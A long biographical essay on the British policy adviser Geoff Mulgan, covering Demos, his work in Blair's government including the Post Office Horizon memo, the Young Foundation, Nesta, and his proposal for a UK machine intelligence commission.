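# The career of Geoff Mulgan, from Demos and Downing Street to AI governance

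## Early career and the founding of Demos, 1982–1997

Sir Geoff Mulgan (born 1961) is a British policy adviser, author and founder of institutions. He co-founded the think tank Demos in 1993 and was its first director. From 1997 to 2004 he worked in Tony Blair's government, where his posts included director of the Strategy Unit and head of policy in the Prime Minister's office. He was the first chief executive of the Young Foundation, a centre for social innovation, from 2004 to 2011, and ran Nesta, Britain's innovation foundation, from 2011 to 2019. He became Professor of Collective Intelligence, Public Policy and Social Innovation at University College London in February 2020, according to his profile at Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy.

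A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches and promotes policy ideas. New Labour was the Labour Party as Blair and Gordon Brown reshaped it from 1994; it governed Britain from 1997 to 2010. The Labour Party (1997) called New Labour a party of ideals "but not of outdated ideology" in its election manifesto, and added, "What counts is what works." A special adviser is a political appointee who advises a British minister and is exempt from the civil service's rule of impartiality. The Cabinet Office (2026) writes in its *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* that special advisers "add a political dimension" to the help ministers get.

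### London, MIT and Gordon Brown

As a teenager working as a hospital porter, Mulgan belonged to the Militant Tendency, a Trotskyist group inside the Labour Party. He admitted this to Fintan O'Toole shortly before the 1997 election, in The Irish Times' *New Labour faces task of rebuilding old social order*. After a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, he went to work in 1982 for the Greater London Council (GLC), the capital's elected authority, then under Labour's Ken Livingstone. He still thought the GLC had been right to bring culture and the environment into politics, but its management had horrified him. He told O'Toole that veterans of the 1968 protests "couldn't run anything at all" and wasted incredible amounts of money.

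In 1984 he moved to the Greater London Enterprise Board as an investment executive, and in 1986, the year Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the GLC, he took up a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These dates come from a Cabinet Office notice of September 2000, as summarised in *Geoff Mulgan*, an entry on Powerbase, a wiki hostile to him. The notice lists one year at MIT, but *The swot who knows best*, a March 1997 profile in The Independent, reports two.

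Mulgan went to MIT to study telecommunications. "I didn't know anything about it and it Seemed Important," he said in *Geoff and Martin's big idea* (The Independent, January 1993). His accounts of what he took from MIT varied a little over time. In 1997 he stressed politics. MIT was full of people who expected technology and capitalism to remake the world, and they struck him as far more convincing revolutionaries than those he had left in London. If the new right was in step with technical change, he reasoned, Thatcherism could hardly be a blip.

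Talking to Anja Kaspersen in January 2024 for Carnegie Council's *Quand la science rencontre le pouvoir, avec Geoff Mulgan* (2024), Mulgan instead emphasised the time he had spent at MIT with people who were then creating the internet. Ever since, he said, he had worried that politicians and technologists do not understand each other, which had resulted in "30 years of mistakes and miscommunications". He may well have tidied the story in looking back over four decades, but the worry fits what he did next, and his later proposals on AI start from it.

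Back in London, he lectured on media and telecommunications at the Polytechnic of Central London, now the University of Westminster, took his doctorate there and worked as a telecommunications consultant. From 1990 he advised Gordon Brown, then Labour's trade and industry spokesman. Labour was in opposition, so Mulgan was not yet a government special adviser. He hoped to follow Brown into government and help write an industrial strategy. After Labour lost the April 1992 election, he became the link between the party and Bill Clinton's presidential campaign, mostly advising the Americans on how to avoid Labour's mistakes.

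### Founding Demos

Martin Jacques, the editor of *Marxism Today*, first had the idea for Demos. He had turned the Communist Party journal into a magazine with readers well beyond the party. He told The Independent that right-wing think tanks had been "intellectual outriders for Thatcherism", and he wanted something similar for the people around his magazine. Labour already had the Institute for Public Policy Research, founded in 1988, but Jacques thought its ties to the party leader's office held it back. He took Mulgan for a walk in Finsbury Park and asked him to be the director.

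Progress was slow. A fund-raising dinner in Islington in September 1992 drew about 95 people, after quarrels over which wing of the Labour Party to invite. Bob Tyrrell, a forecaster who joined the advisory council, still found the evening too left-wing. Demos got going because Labour's defeat freed Mulgan to work on it full-time and because he raised £100,000 from a handful of companies and a trade union. Tim Pendry, a communications adviser who helped, claims a good share of the credit in his memoir *Demos*. He says the founders had been seeking small sums from Labour networks that had no money, and that he told them to go to business instead and to fill half the advisory board from the private sector "as ideological cover". Pendry later lost sympathy with the whole project, so his tone needs some discounting, but he quotes a letter of May 1993 in which Mulgan called Pendry's role in marketing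 Demos to the private sector unmatched.

The launch followed in March 1993. Demos consisted of Mulgan, one assistant and a ten-foot-square room in Victoria.

Demos complained that political parties had become slow. Its launch statement, published in The Independent as *Sending brainwaves over the heads of the grey suits*, said new ideas were now more likely to come from a company laboratory, an environmental campaign or a voluntary organisation than from government. It argued that power had moved from the state to markets, media and international finance, and noted that Labour had barely more than 200,000 members. Mulgan also argued that Britain expected its members of Parliament to represent a constituency, supply the pool of ministers, oversee the government and be expert legislators, and that they did none of these jobs well.

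He also thought that left against right was the wrong argument. He suggested that a newer division lay between those who wanted pupils to learn at their own pace on computers and those who wanted them in rows following a standard curriculum, and that on this he might agree with someone on the far right. He said information technology increasingly let people help themselves, so the left's habit of having government solve their problems made little sense. One politician retorted that this left out the unemployed, who were far from feeling empowered by information technology. The objection was fair, and Demos faced versions of it for years.

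The founders promised a network with "a centre, not a top" instead of the usual pyramid with a guru at the top. Full-time and part-time partners, each with their own contacts, came together for particular projects and seminars. The advisory council ranged from Stuart Hall, a leading thinker of the New Left, to Sir Douglas Hague, who had advised Thatcher. The Independent reported that by early 1997 Demos had about a dozen young staff, 2,000 subscribers paying £50 each and a turnover of more than £600,000. Mulgan wanted at least half its writers to be people he had not known a year earlier. In one week that winter Demos held three seminars, one of them for seven members of the Cabinet Office, who still served a Conservative government.

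Demos modelled itself on the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank that began work in 1955 and spent some twenty years on the fringe before Thatcher's circle took up its ideas. In Times Higher Education's *Demos's brave new words* (1997), the historian Richard Cockett called Demos a "self-conscious imitation" of the IEA and a tribute to it. Arthur Seldon of the IEA used to compare its work to heavy artillery, because its ideas cleared the way and left the close fighting to others. Demos copied this division of labour and the IEA's patience, expecting most of its ideas to take five to ten years to become mainstream. Seldon also gave Demos informal advice.

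The IEA existed to spread the economic liberalism of Friedrich Hayek, so its aims were clear and people could eventually judge whether it had achieved them. Demos had no such doctrine. Before its launch, one of its discussion groups, on alternatives to the Maastricht treaty, had already folded because the members could not agree. Mulgan's own test of success was that people would "talk about politics in a different way", which is hard to measure.

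### What Demos proposed

The first pamphlet Mulgan planned was on tax. He objected that taxes go into a central pool for officials to share out, and wanted to tie particular taxes much more closely to particular spending. A general election could then include a separate question on whether health spending should rise. He pointed out that many people might want to vote Conservative and also want more money for health, but the ballot gave them no way to express that. He developed the idea in an essay with Robin Murray, which appeared in *Life After Politics*, the Demos anthology Mulgan edited. In 1997, The Independent's *A week in books* picked out the essay as one of the best in the anthology.

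Mulgan and colleagues' *The British Spring* (1997), a 58-page "manifesto for the election after next" published in March, contained the fullest set of proposals. Simon Midgley (1997), in *The tanks that think*, described it as a programme for ten to fifteen years. Community boards would decide whether an accused person should go before a court or to a voluntary agency. Adults could buy drugs legally under strict regulation. Cannabis would be taxed like nicotine, while heroin and cocaine would be taxed much more heavily. The school-leaving age would eventually fall to 14, and pupils would then spend four years combining study, work experience and community activity. Midgley noted that three-quarters of homes were to have email by 2003.

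The authors also proposed a service year, in which young people would do three three-month placements in different parts of the country for a small wage. To pay for all their proposals, they listed more than 40 spending cuts, including an end to public money for the Church of England and the Royal Family. They counted the long-term savings from legal euthanasia too, but insisted that the main justification for it had to be ethical.

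### Three books on networks and politics

Mulgan published three books of his own in these years. *Communication and Control* (1991), about the economics of electronic networks, is darker than his later reputation as an enthusiast would suggest. In it he argued that new communication technologies were transforming social, political and economic life, but could also allow much more rigid and centralised control over people at home, at work and in public.

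In *Politics in an Antipolitical Age* (1994), Mulgan asked what politics is for once people have turned away from it, a question he had raised with The Independent the year before. He argued that the biggest political issues of the age, the environment and the sexual revolution, had happened "despite, not because of politicians", yet people still expected political systems to solve their problems. According to the publisher's summary, his answer was that a new politics was slowly emerging around the quality and reciprocity of relationships. Its chapters cover subjects including equality, citizens' responsibilities, the public sector, television and democracy beyond the nation state, the last written with his Demos colleague Helen Wilkinson.

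*Connexity* (1997) brought the two subjects together. Its title is an old English word that Mulgan revived to mean interdependence. Mulgan argued that people had more freedom than ever over how to live, whom to love and what to believe, but also depended on one another more than ever, through financial markets, the internet and the ecosystem. He argued that freedom therefore created its own problems, as when individual choices to drive led to congestion, dirty air and decaying cities. In his account, societies move from dependence on tradition and hierarchy, through the independence of liberal individualism, to a conscious interdependence. To get there, he wanted schools, families and firms to teach cooperation, and governments to regain authority by becoming more democratic, including through electronic voting and citizens' juries, rather than by restoring the old authority.

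Reviewers preferred the book's question to its answer. The sociologist Anthony Giddens (1997), in *Books: All together now*, welcomed its stand against prophets of moral decay but found much of the discussion superficial, "with too many difficulties skated over too easily". Prospect's *Only connections* called the book brilliant but identified a flaw in its scheme. It argued that independence and interdependence cannot be successive stages, because a motorist's independence already depends on roads, petrol stations and law. Mulgan could at most ask people to become more aware of a dependence they already have.

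Mulgan has become more critical of the book over time. Twenty years on, in Nesta's *Connectedness and connexity*, he thought he had got many of the big issues right, and said the book had covered fake news and the isolating effects of social media. He conceded that he had underestimated the inequalities networks would bring and had not predicted the scale of the platform monopolies. In 2024 he told the Carnegie Council, "I think I greatly underestimated many of the pathologies of the internet," and said he had probably been too optimistic. He meant business models that exploit people's compulsions and amplify lies, which almost none of the internet's builders he knew had foreseen either. The admission is a little odd given his 1991 book, because he had worried early about control from the centre but much less about companies that would profit from compulsive use.

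### Critics and influence

The harshest attack came after Labour had won. In *The Blair Tank's Blitzkrieg*, published in the conservative weekly The Spectator, Robert Taylor (1997) called Demos a triumph of "marketing over substance", with an endless flow of pamphlets shaped by an instinct for what the media likes. He thought it worse that Demos had almost nothing to offer the poor, and he quoted a damaging remark by Ian Christie, who was by then running the organisation: "Equality is not a Demos word."

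Cockett made a milder version of the complaint about substance. He thought Demos offered plenty of broad principles but often too few specific proposals, and was much too fond of management jargon. However, he was reviewing the anthology, and *The British Spring* did contain specific proposals, including selling heroin over the counter. Christie's remark about the poor stands, but it was not Mulgan's view. Mulgan told O'Toole that class was still the most important issue in Britain, and one listener recalled in openDemocracy's *Mulgan says sod em* hearing him say in 1996 that there was no point in a Labour government that did not reduce inequality.

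Taylor also provides good evidence of Demos's influence, though that was not his purpose. He called it the Prime Minister's favourite think tank and traced Blair's image of Britain as a "young country" to it. He thought the phrase "social exclusion", meaning being cut off from work and ordinary society, was "very Demos". Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, listed social exclusion as Mulgan's brief in Downing Street that October. O'Toole, too, gave Demos part of the credit for turning the old left into New Labour. This evidence concerns language and people, and is much weaker on policy, since the Blair government neither legalised drugs nor lowered the school-leaving age to 14. Cockett judged that Demos was "timely and relevant" and that some of its ideas would deservedly sink, which seems about right.

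Mulgan stopped running Demos in 1997 and gave up the directorship in 1998, so accounts of when he left give both years. Hansard for 2 June 1997 lists him among Blair's new special advisers in the Downing Street Policy Unit, and in November Taylor found Christie in charge "in his absence". Demos began advertising for a new director only in October 1998, after Mulgan had left for what The Independent's *Demos advertises for director* (1998) called a full-time Downing Street post. His successor, Tom Bentley, was director from 1999, according to Communities in Control's *Tom Bentley*.

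## In Tony Blair's government, 1997–2004

Mulgan became a special adviser on social policy straight after the May 1997 election and left that job in August 2000. On 11 September 2000 he became director of the Performance and Innovation Unit (PIU), the Cabinet Office team that worked on long-term and cross-department policy. In 2002 the PIU merged with the Forward Strategy Unit, which he also headed, to form the Strategy Unit, with Mulgan as director. From September 2003 he was also head of policy at Number 10. Powerbase gives the exact dates, and Mulgan described the same sequence in evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022). A 2009 openDemocracy article wrongly describes him as head of policy in 1997.

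Mulgan covered social exclusion, urban regeneration and the welfare-to-work programme. He also helped set up new teams inside government, including the Social Exclusion Unit.

### The Horizon memo

Horizon was a computer system for Britain's post offices. John Major's Conservative government had ordered it from ICL, a Fujitsu company, under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), in which a private firm pays for a public project up front and recovers the cost over many years. It was at first meant mainly to let people collect welfare benefits at the counter with a swipe card. By September 1998 it was years late and departments were fighting over it. The social security department wanted to pay benefits straight into bank accounts, while the trade department wanted to protect the post offices that depended on benefit customers.

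The Treasury set up a working group to find a way out, and Mulgan represented Number 10 on it. He told the inquiry that colleagues already covered both departments and that he could not quite remember why he was on the group. He supposed it was because he was more neutral and knew something about technology.

He mostly listened, and was surprised by how little the group discussed whether the technology worked. They talked about money, and at most one person in the room had a technical background. Meanwhile, people in the computer industry were telling him off the record that the system probably had deeper flaws than the card. He said he had no time to investigate this and probably lacked the ability.

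On 9 December 1998, Mulgan told Blair in *Horizon, ICL and the Post Office* (Mulgan, 1998) that the project was nearly three years behind schedule and that spending on it would reach about £5 billion by 2008. ICL had improved its offer and a settlement was within reach, but he advised against accepting it. His main objection was to the benefit card, which he thought over-engineered, very expensive and likely to be obsolete soon. He argued that continuing would tie the government to the system for 10 to 12 years, while cancelling would release £2–3 billion over a decade to automate post offices another way.

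He weighed that against the fears of sub-postmasters, who ran their branches as their own businesses, 270 jobs at ICL, and the damage to relations with Fujitsu. He conceded that most factors seemed to favour continuing, but thought that in the long run a deal would leave both with a system that was "hugely expensive, inflexible, inappropriate and possibly unreliable".

In his memo to Blair, Mulgan recommended rejecting ICL's offer on Horizon and then seeking a new deal with the company, without the card and built around banking services. Lord Falconer, a minister, broadly agreed. ICL might refuse, which would probably end the project, but Mulgan judged the case for cancellation "just" strong enough to warrant that risk. He told the inquiry that his instinct had been to recommend cancelling outright, but that Jeremy Heywood, who ran Blair's private office, had let him know this was not really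 an option politically.

Blair focused on the right point, Mulgan's statement that the system itself was flawed. In his note at the bottom of the memo, quoted in *First Witness Statement of Sir Anthony Charles Lynton Blair* (Blair, 2022), he said he would have favoured ICL's deal but for this statement, and added that "surely there must be a clear view on this". In the official reply on 14 December, *Horizon, ICL and the Post Office*, Heywood (1998) passed on Blair's concern about the card and his preference for keeping the project and improving the card over time, but left out his question about the system. Mulgan did not know why, but guessed that the Treasury might have warned that reopening the question of the technology would delay a deal.

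As Blair remembers it, he did get an answer. He says he made clear that the project should not go on if the product was unreliable, and that he then received the necessary reassurances. He cites plans for live trials in 300 offices and a letter of 10 December in which Peter Mandelson, the trade secretary, said that independent experts had judged the system viable and robust. Mulgan told the inquiry that he had not known of any such finding and that the letter read like standard departmental advocacy, though he accepted that some expert work must lie behind it. BBC News' *Tony Blair was warned Horizon IT system could be flawed, documents show* reported that Mandelson also warned in the letter of "political fallout" from post office closures, so it was hardly a neutral technical opinion.

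Mulgan also let the matter drop. His next minute to Blair, on Christmas Eve, did not mention whether the system worked, and by April 1999 he was briefing Blair on how to reassure Fujitsu. A compromise based on smartcards nearly went through, but Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, objected to the extra spending. Heywood's record of their discussion in May called termination probably the "most rational option", but Blair did not want to cause a huge row over rural post offices or put ICL's future at risk. Ministers eventually dropped the benefit card and kept Horizon, and post offices began using it that year for tasks such as accounting and stocktaking.

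The software then made it look as if money was missing from branches where none was, and prosecutors charged more than 900 people. Nothing in the papers from 1998 suggests that Mulgan or anyone else foresaw this. He was right about the software's unreliability, but he had raised it only as a possibility and could not fully remember what evidence he had for it. It is also far from clear that his preferred deal would have prevented the scandal. Ministers eventually removed the card, his main target, but kept the software that ruined people. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published a first volume on the human impact and redress in July 2025. A year later he was still working on the rest, according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026).

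In May 1999 Mulgan drafted a note on the lessons, and began it by calling Horizon "a disastrous project from beginning to end". He wanted serious fallback options for any project of that size, and he thought it wrong to make ministers and generalist officials decide on extremely complex technology. He wrote that almost every supposed fact had turned out to be unreliable. In the version quoted in ITV News' *The government was advised Horizon was a 'disastrous project' more than 24* (2024), he also wrote that government should be bolder about cutting its losses, and that the case for termination had been clear 12 months earlier, which was before he joined the working group.

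### From adviser to civil servant

The move to the PIU changed his legal position more than it changed his proximity to Blair. He now had to be impartial, and he could have stayed on under a Conservative government, whereas a special adviser leaves when the minister does. He could also run a large team of officials without needing special authority. The House of Commons' *The Centre of Government* (2005) names only Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, and Alastair Campbell, his communications director, as special advisers with executive authority over civil servants.

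The opposition saw Mulgan as a political appointee moving into a neutral post. Times Higher Education's *Opposition questions Whitehall appointment* (2000) reported that the appointment had revived complaints about the politicisation of Whitehall, although he had come through the official civil service procedures. The complaints had some force, since he had spent three years as Blair's political adviser and from 2003 ran both the Prime Minister's policy team and an impartial unit.

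### How the Strategy Unit worked

According to Public Finance's *Chakrabarti accepts top Cabinet Office economics post* (2000), the PIU had started in 1998 under Suma Chakrabarti, an official on loan from the Department for International Development. It had 31 people in October 2000, according to Hansard's *Performance and Innovation Unit* (2000). By Mulgan's account, the Strategy Unit reached about 150 at its peak. Half were civil servants on secondment from departments, and half came from business, universities, charities and elsewhere.

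Until the merger, the Forward Strategy Unit gave Blair and other ministers internal advice and reported directly to him, while the PIU reported to him through the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, as Blair explained in Hansard (2002). The PIU also published its work. A list in Hansard (2001), mostly from before Mulgan's time, includes reports on adoption, electronic government and the post office network.

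*Professional policy and strategy* (Mulgan, 2003), a set of slides for a talk in Tokyo, uses the unit's 2002 childcare study to show how a review ran. The team began by asking whether childcare was failing or would fail in future, and if so, whether and how government should step in. They then built an issue tree, splitting this question into smaller ones until each could be answered with evidence, such as whether parents could afford a place or whether demand would outstrip supply.

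Next they summarised some twenty studies, most of them American, noting whether each had found effects on outcomes such as children's school results, mothers' employment and later crime. Finally they modelled the policy options. One projection for March 2006 had 90,320 net new places helping 127,468 children. The second figure rests on an assumption that each place for a child under five would serve 1.3 children and each place for an older child 1.75, so it is much less exact than it looks. The model counted places but could not measure the quality of care. It included children's centres, which later became a large national programme.

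Horizon led more directly to a review of PFI. Under the PFI contract, ICL had denied the Post Office information about the system's design. Mulgan concluded that such contracts might be reasonable for buildings but did not work for complex computer projects, where the company, the buyer and the users have to work together. He told the inquiry he thought Whitehall had been very hostile to the recommendations at first but had later adopted nearly all of them. Another review, on how government handles risk, dealt with a pattern he also saw in Horizon, in which people low in a hierarchy spot problems and those above them filter out the warnings.

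The unit continued for about six years after he left. In 2009 Anthony Barnett, openDemocracy's founding editor, recalled it as a centre for cutting-edge international comparisons and asked, "Where is it now?" David Cameron's coalition closed it in 2010.

### How governments learn

Mulgan set out the thinking behind this in *Global comparisons in policy-making*, an openDemocracy essay he wrote in 2003 while still running the unit. He argued that governments increasingly borrow from one another. Britain had taken tax credits from the United States, neighbourhood wardens from the Netherlands and restorative justice from New Zealand. Countries borrow a concept and have to adapt it, he argued, and practice often comes before theory, as when several governments stumbled on Keynesian policies before Keynes formalised them.

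Mulgan thought that how a government should learn depended on how settled a field was. In much of economics and preventive health, experts broadly knew what worked, so a government could trust them and compare itself with the best. In education or pensions, the old policies were failing, the professions might resist change, and good ideas were more likely to come from the margins. In fields such as biotechnology, online privacy and electronic government, nobody knew what worked and experts were barely ahead of amateurs, so a government could only watch closely and try to make fewer mistakes.

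Tom Bentley, his successor at Demos, replied in openDemocracy's *Governance as learning*. He thought highly of the Strategy Unit but said that immigration officers and social workers, not only the centre, had to be able to learn and adapt. Citizens also needed a continuous part in decisions, or the new trade in ideas would belong to "an articulate and professional elite". Barnett made a similar but milder criticism in openDemocracy's *A new way for British government?* (2003). He admired the essay's openness but thought its closing appeal to judgment showed a trace of the old Whitehall self-confidence. Horizon supports Bentley, because people lower down knew of the flaws, and comparisons with Denmark would not have brought that knowledge to the Prime Minister.

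### Two books and a label

*Good and Bad Power* (2006) makes a moral case for government. Mulgan argues that people everywhere have wanted much the same things from their rulers: protection, welfare, justice and truth. He says they accept power as good when it provides these. He draws on ancient Mesopotamia, India and China as well as Europe. He also claims that government is becoming more moral, because new knowledge has made states more powerful but also more dependent on their citizens and accountable to them.

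Reviewing Mulgan's book *Good and Bad Power* in The Independent, the philosopher John Gray (2006) found the history bold and persuasive but the account of the present much less so. He thought Mulgan's career near the top had given him a keen sense of how hard governing is but had made him markedly reluctant to admit government's mistakes. Gray wrote that a reader would hardly suspect that Blair's government had helped launch a ruinous war in Iraq, and that the book barely discussed how governments had earned the public's distrust. His claim that results hardly mattered any more in policy-making is too sweeping, since Blair's government had people counting nursery places. His complaint about mistakes is harder to answer. Mulgan had listed "knowing when to say sorry" among the ways to restore trust when he spoke in Tokyo three months after the invasion, and he had been scathing about Horizon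 in private, but the book, on Gray's account, is much gentler.

*The Art of Public Strategy* (Oxford University Press, 2009) is about how public bodies can plan and act for the long term. The Tokyo slides had already listed what Mulgan looked for in good strategy, including sound evidence, robustness over long periods and a realistic view of what organisations can deliver.

In May 2006 John Harris of The Guardian called Mulgan "the ultimate New Labourite", a label Powerbase repeats. It fits his ideas rather well. In his 2003 essay, Mulgan wrote that most governments now profess to care more about what works than about ideology, which is close to the wording of Labour's 1997 manifesto. He also accepted a CBE, a national honour, in June 2004 for his work in the Prime Minister's office.

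It describes his loyalty less well. He left later that year for the Young Foundation, giving up what Barnett called an "unsackable" post, and criticised the sale of peerages. Barnett thought he had embraced New Labour without compromising his principles for it. At a Demos relaunch in 2009, with Labour still in office, Mulgan pointed out that "Demos" is an anagram of "Sod em" and joked that the country once again had a government that had lost its way.

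## The Young Foundation, Nesta and first proposals on AI, 2004–2019

In September 2004 Mulgan became director of the Institute of Community Studies in east London. Michael Young, the sociologist who wrote Labour's 1945 manifesto and coined the word "meritocracy", had founded it in 1953. Young, who died in 2002, studied how people lived and then set up organisations to supply what they lacked. The Young Foundation credits him with a part in creating the Open University, the consumer group Which? and the telephone health service NHS Direct.

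In 2005 the institute merged with the Mutual Aid Centre, which Young had also founded, and was renamed after him. The new body aimed to "re-energise" his combination of research and action, according to SourceWatch's *Young Foundation*. Mulgan was its first chief executive and stayed until 2011. The Centre for Science and Policy dates his tenure from 2004 because it counts his months at the institute before the merger, while Powerbase's *Young Foundation* dates it from 2005.

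### Social innovation and the Studio Schools

The foundation worked on social innovation, meaning new services, organisations or practices that meet social needs, as distinct from new technology or products. The Open University, for example, used existing services, television and the post, to let people without school qualifications take a degree at home.

The foundation says it has incubated more than 80 organisations, a total that goes back to 1953. The most famous are Young's, but LittleSis lists several from Mulgan's time, including the Social Innovation Exchange, an international network, and Uprising, which trains young people for leadership. Another was Action for Happiness, which he co-founded with the economist Richard Layard and the headmaster Anthony Seldon, whose father Arthur had advised Demos.

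In 2010 Mulgan published *The Open Book of Social Innovation* with Robin Murray, his co-author on tax at Demos, and Julie Caulier-Grice. The book describes six stages of social innovation: a prompt such as a crisis or new evidence, a proposal, a prototype, regular income to sustain the idea, its spread to other places, and change in a whole system. They did not expect every idea to go through the stages in order.

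The Studio Schools went through most of them. Many teenagers were bored at school, while employers complained that school-leavers could not work in teams or manage their time. In response, the foundation proposed small state schools, with about 300 pupils aged 14 to 19, that kept roughly office hours. Pupils would learn much of the curriculum through projects for real businesses, each would have a personal coach, and the older ones would do paid work. *The British Spring*, the Demos manifesto of 1997, had already called for pupils to combine study with work experience from the age of 14.

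The first two schools opened in 2010, in Luton and Huddersfield. The coalition government liked the model and several dozen more followed, but many of them later closed. Most English pupils start secondary school at 11 and stay until at least 16, so a Studio School had to persuade families to move a child halfway through. Other schools had little reason to help, since they lost funding for each pupil who left. A school designed for 300 pupils also has little money to spare if it recruits only half that number. In the terms of the *Open Book*, the model spread before anyone had shown that it could sustain itself. The teaching may have been fine, and the foundation had designed the school well, but it had paid too little attention to the wider school system.

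Nottingham Trent University gave Mulgan an honorary degree in 2010, his last full year at the foundation.

### Nesta

Mulgan moved to Nesta in June 2011. Parliament had created it in 1998 as a public body, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, and its endowment of about £250 million came from the National Lottery. In 2010 the coalition decided to move it out of the public sector, and in April 2012 it became an independent charity and kept its endowment. The same government had closed the Strategy Unit, but ministers could not close the organisation Mulgan now ran, and it did not have to ask them for money each year.

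It used that freedom to do several jobs that usually belong to separate organisations. Mulgan's overview of its AI work, written for Nesta, gives examples. As an investor, Nesta backed Featurespace, which detects fraud, and CogBooks, whose software adapts lessons to each student. Its researchers used machine learning to read company websites and online job advertisements, which gave them a more current picture of the economy than business surveys could. It also ran pilots in London and Essex that analysed past cases of housing violations and modern slavery to help officials predict where the next ones might be.

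Some of the sums were small. ShareLab Scotland, Nesta's grant scheme for local sharing platforms, which Nicola Sturgeon launched in 2018, had £172,000. The overview also covers activity much better than results. It does not report whether the London and Essex predictions were accurate, which is surprising because Mulgan's Strategy Unit had counted nursery places exactly.

### *Big Mind* and collective intelligence

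*The Locust and the Bee* (2013) was Mulgan's response to the financial crisis. He argued that capitalism rewards both people who create value for others, the bees, and people who take value from others, the locusts. He wanted governments to favour the bees and restrain the locusts, and expected care, health and education to make up more of the economy.

*Big Mind* (2017) was more ambitious and bears directly on his later work. It is about collective intelligence, the ability of groups, often aided by machines, to observe, reason and decide together. Mulgan started from the belief that smart technologies had multiplied while many of the systems using them had become stupider. His favourite example was Facebook, which optimised for clicks and badly damaged democracy, which he called a neighbouring system.

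He restated the core of the theory in a later Nesta essay, *Intelligence as an outcome not an input*. He argued that real-world intelligence has many components, including observation, memory, creativity, coordination, judgement and wisdom, and that a group can be excellent at one and hopeless at another. He thought machines were good at predicting from large datasets and organising large amounts of memory, but offered very little where people had to make nuanced judgements under uncertainty. Anyone who wanted intelligent results therefore had to combine people and machines deliberately, with shared categories, incentives for people to pass on what they know, and defences against bias. He wanted humans and machines to supervise each other.

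He called such combinations "assemblies" and used air pollution in a city as an example in a Cambridge lecture in June 2017, summarised in the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017). Sensors can measure the pollution and software can forecast it, but someone still has to decide what to do about traffic and then check whether it worked.

The same example illustrates the three kinds, or loops, of learning that Mulgan distinguished. In the first loop, the forecast improves as new readings arrive. In the second, people realise that their categories are wrong, perhaps because they have been measuring cars when the pollution comes from wood stoves. In the third, the city changes who measures, who decides and who checks. Mulgan thought AI was good at the first, of little help with the second and even less suited to the third.

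This part has dated because he wrote it before large language models became capable and widely used, and his distinction between what machines do well and badly no longer holds. His point about organisations has lasted better, since a city council can ignore even a superb forecast, as he had learned from Horizon.

A more serious weakness is that he had few working examples. He admitted in the essay that he had "searched long and hard, without success" for approaches to AI that really started from outcomes, and that people who claimed to design whole systems went silent when he asked for their methods. In Cambridge he conceded that assemblies lacked good theories, people with the skills to run them and a viable way of paying for them. *Big Mind* makes a strong case that someone should develop this discipline, but is less convincing as evidence that the discipline exists. Nesta set up a Centre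 for Collective Intelligence Design to work on it, and Mulgan complained that AI received many thousands of times more investment.

*Social Innovation* (2019), his last book at Nesta, returned to the subject of his Young Foundation years and discussed how societies find the power to change themselves.

### The Machine Intelligence Commission

In July 2015 Nesta published Harry Armstrong's *Machines That Learn in the Wild*, a report on learning algorithms. In February 2016 Mulgan gave a talk at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. He turned it into a paper, *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, which proposed a new public institution to oversee algorithms, machine learning and the uses of big data.

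The commission would be able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" the technology as it developed. According to Nesta's overview, it would also guide behaviour, norms and rules, and would have "some formal powers of investigation and action". So its role would go beyond giving advice, but stop well short of approving every algorithm before use.

Mulgan based his argument for it on trust. He argued that the public would get the full benefit of the new tools only if it trusted them, and that it should trust them only on the basis of real knowledge. Since most people cannot examine an algorithm themselves, progress required an institution that could do so for them, and the industry had as much reason to want one as anybody.

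His best precedent was the regulation of human fertilisation. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into the ethics of embryo research and fertility treatment. The inquiry recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the rule into law in 1990 and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects clinics and laboratories. Research went ahead and the public largely accepted it.

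He contrasted this with GM crops and personal health data, where he thought a lack of trust had held back progress. Not long before, in 2014, NHS England had paused care.data, a plan to pool family doctors' records, after an outcry over consent.

The precedents only partly support the paper's argument. Expert committees vetted GM crops in Britain throughout the 1990s and the public turned against the crops anyway, so inspection does not always earn trust. Fertility treatment also gave people children they badly wanted, while few shoppers could see what a GM tomato did for them. By July 2018 Mulgan had moved towards this view, telling Nesta's FutureFest festival that the GM and nuclear industries had "failed to think hard enough about who benefits". The difference in benefits explains the public's reactions better than inspection does, and inspectors can do little to change it.

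A speaker in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) praised the Warnock report as a British model for AI and noted that scientists in the early 1980s could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The 14-day limit therefore did not restrict their work when it was set. In 2016, by contrast, algorithms were already being used to make decisions about millions of people, so limiting them would have cost somebody money immediately.

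### What Parliament and the government did with it

*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the report of an inquiry by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, quoted Mulgan's complaint that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". It also described his commission and compared its powers to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing expert body that investigated and advised from 1970 until the coalition abolished it in 2011. The Royal Commission was a much weaker model than the fertilisation authority, because it could not license anyone or shut anything down.

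The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Turing Institute. They did not credit the idea to Nesta, and four research groups concerned with risks to humanity's future, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had also jointly asked for a "Warnock-style" commission. The committee's version would set out principles, advise the government and promote public debate, but would have no powers of inspection. The MPs thought it too soon for sector-wide rules. The trade body techUK had warned them that over-regulation could stifle innovation. The roboticist Alan Winfield had made a point closer to Mulgan's, that people trust airlines partly because investigators examine every accident.

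The government replied in 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. Their report covered data protection but did not tackle algorithms in general, as a committee of MPs complained in a later report. In autumn 2017, after what the committee called "some false starts", the Chancellor promised money for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

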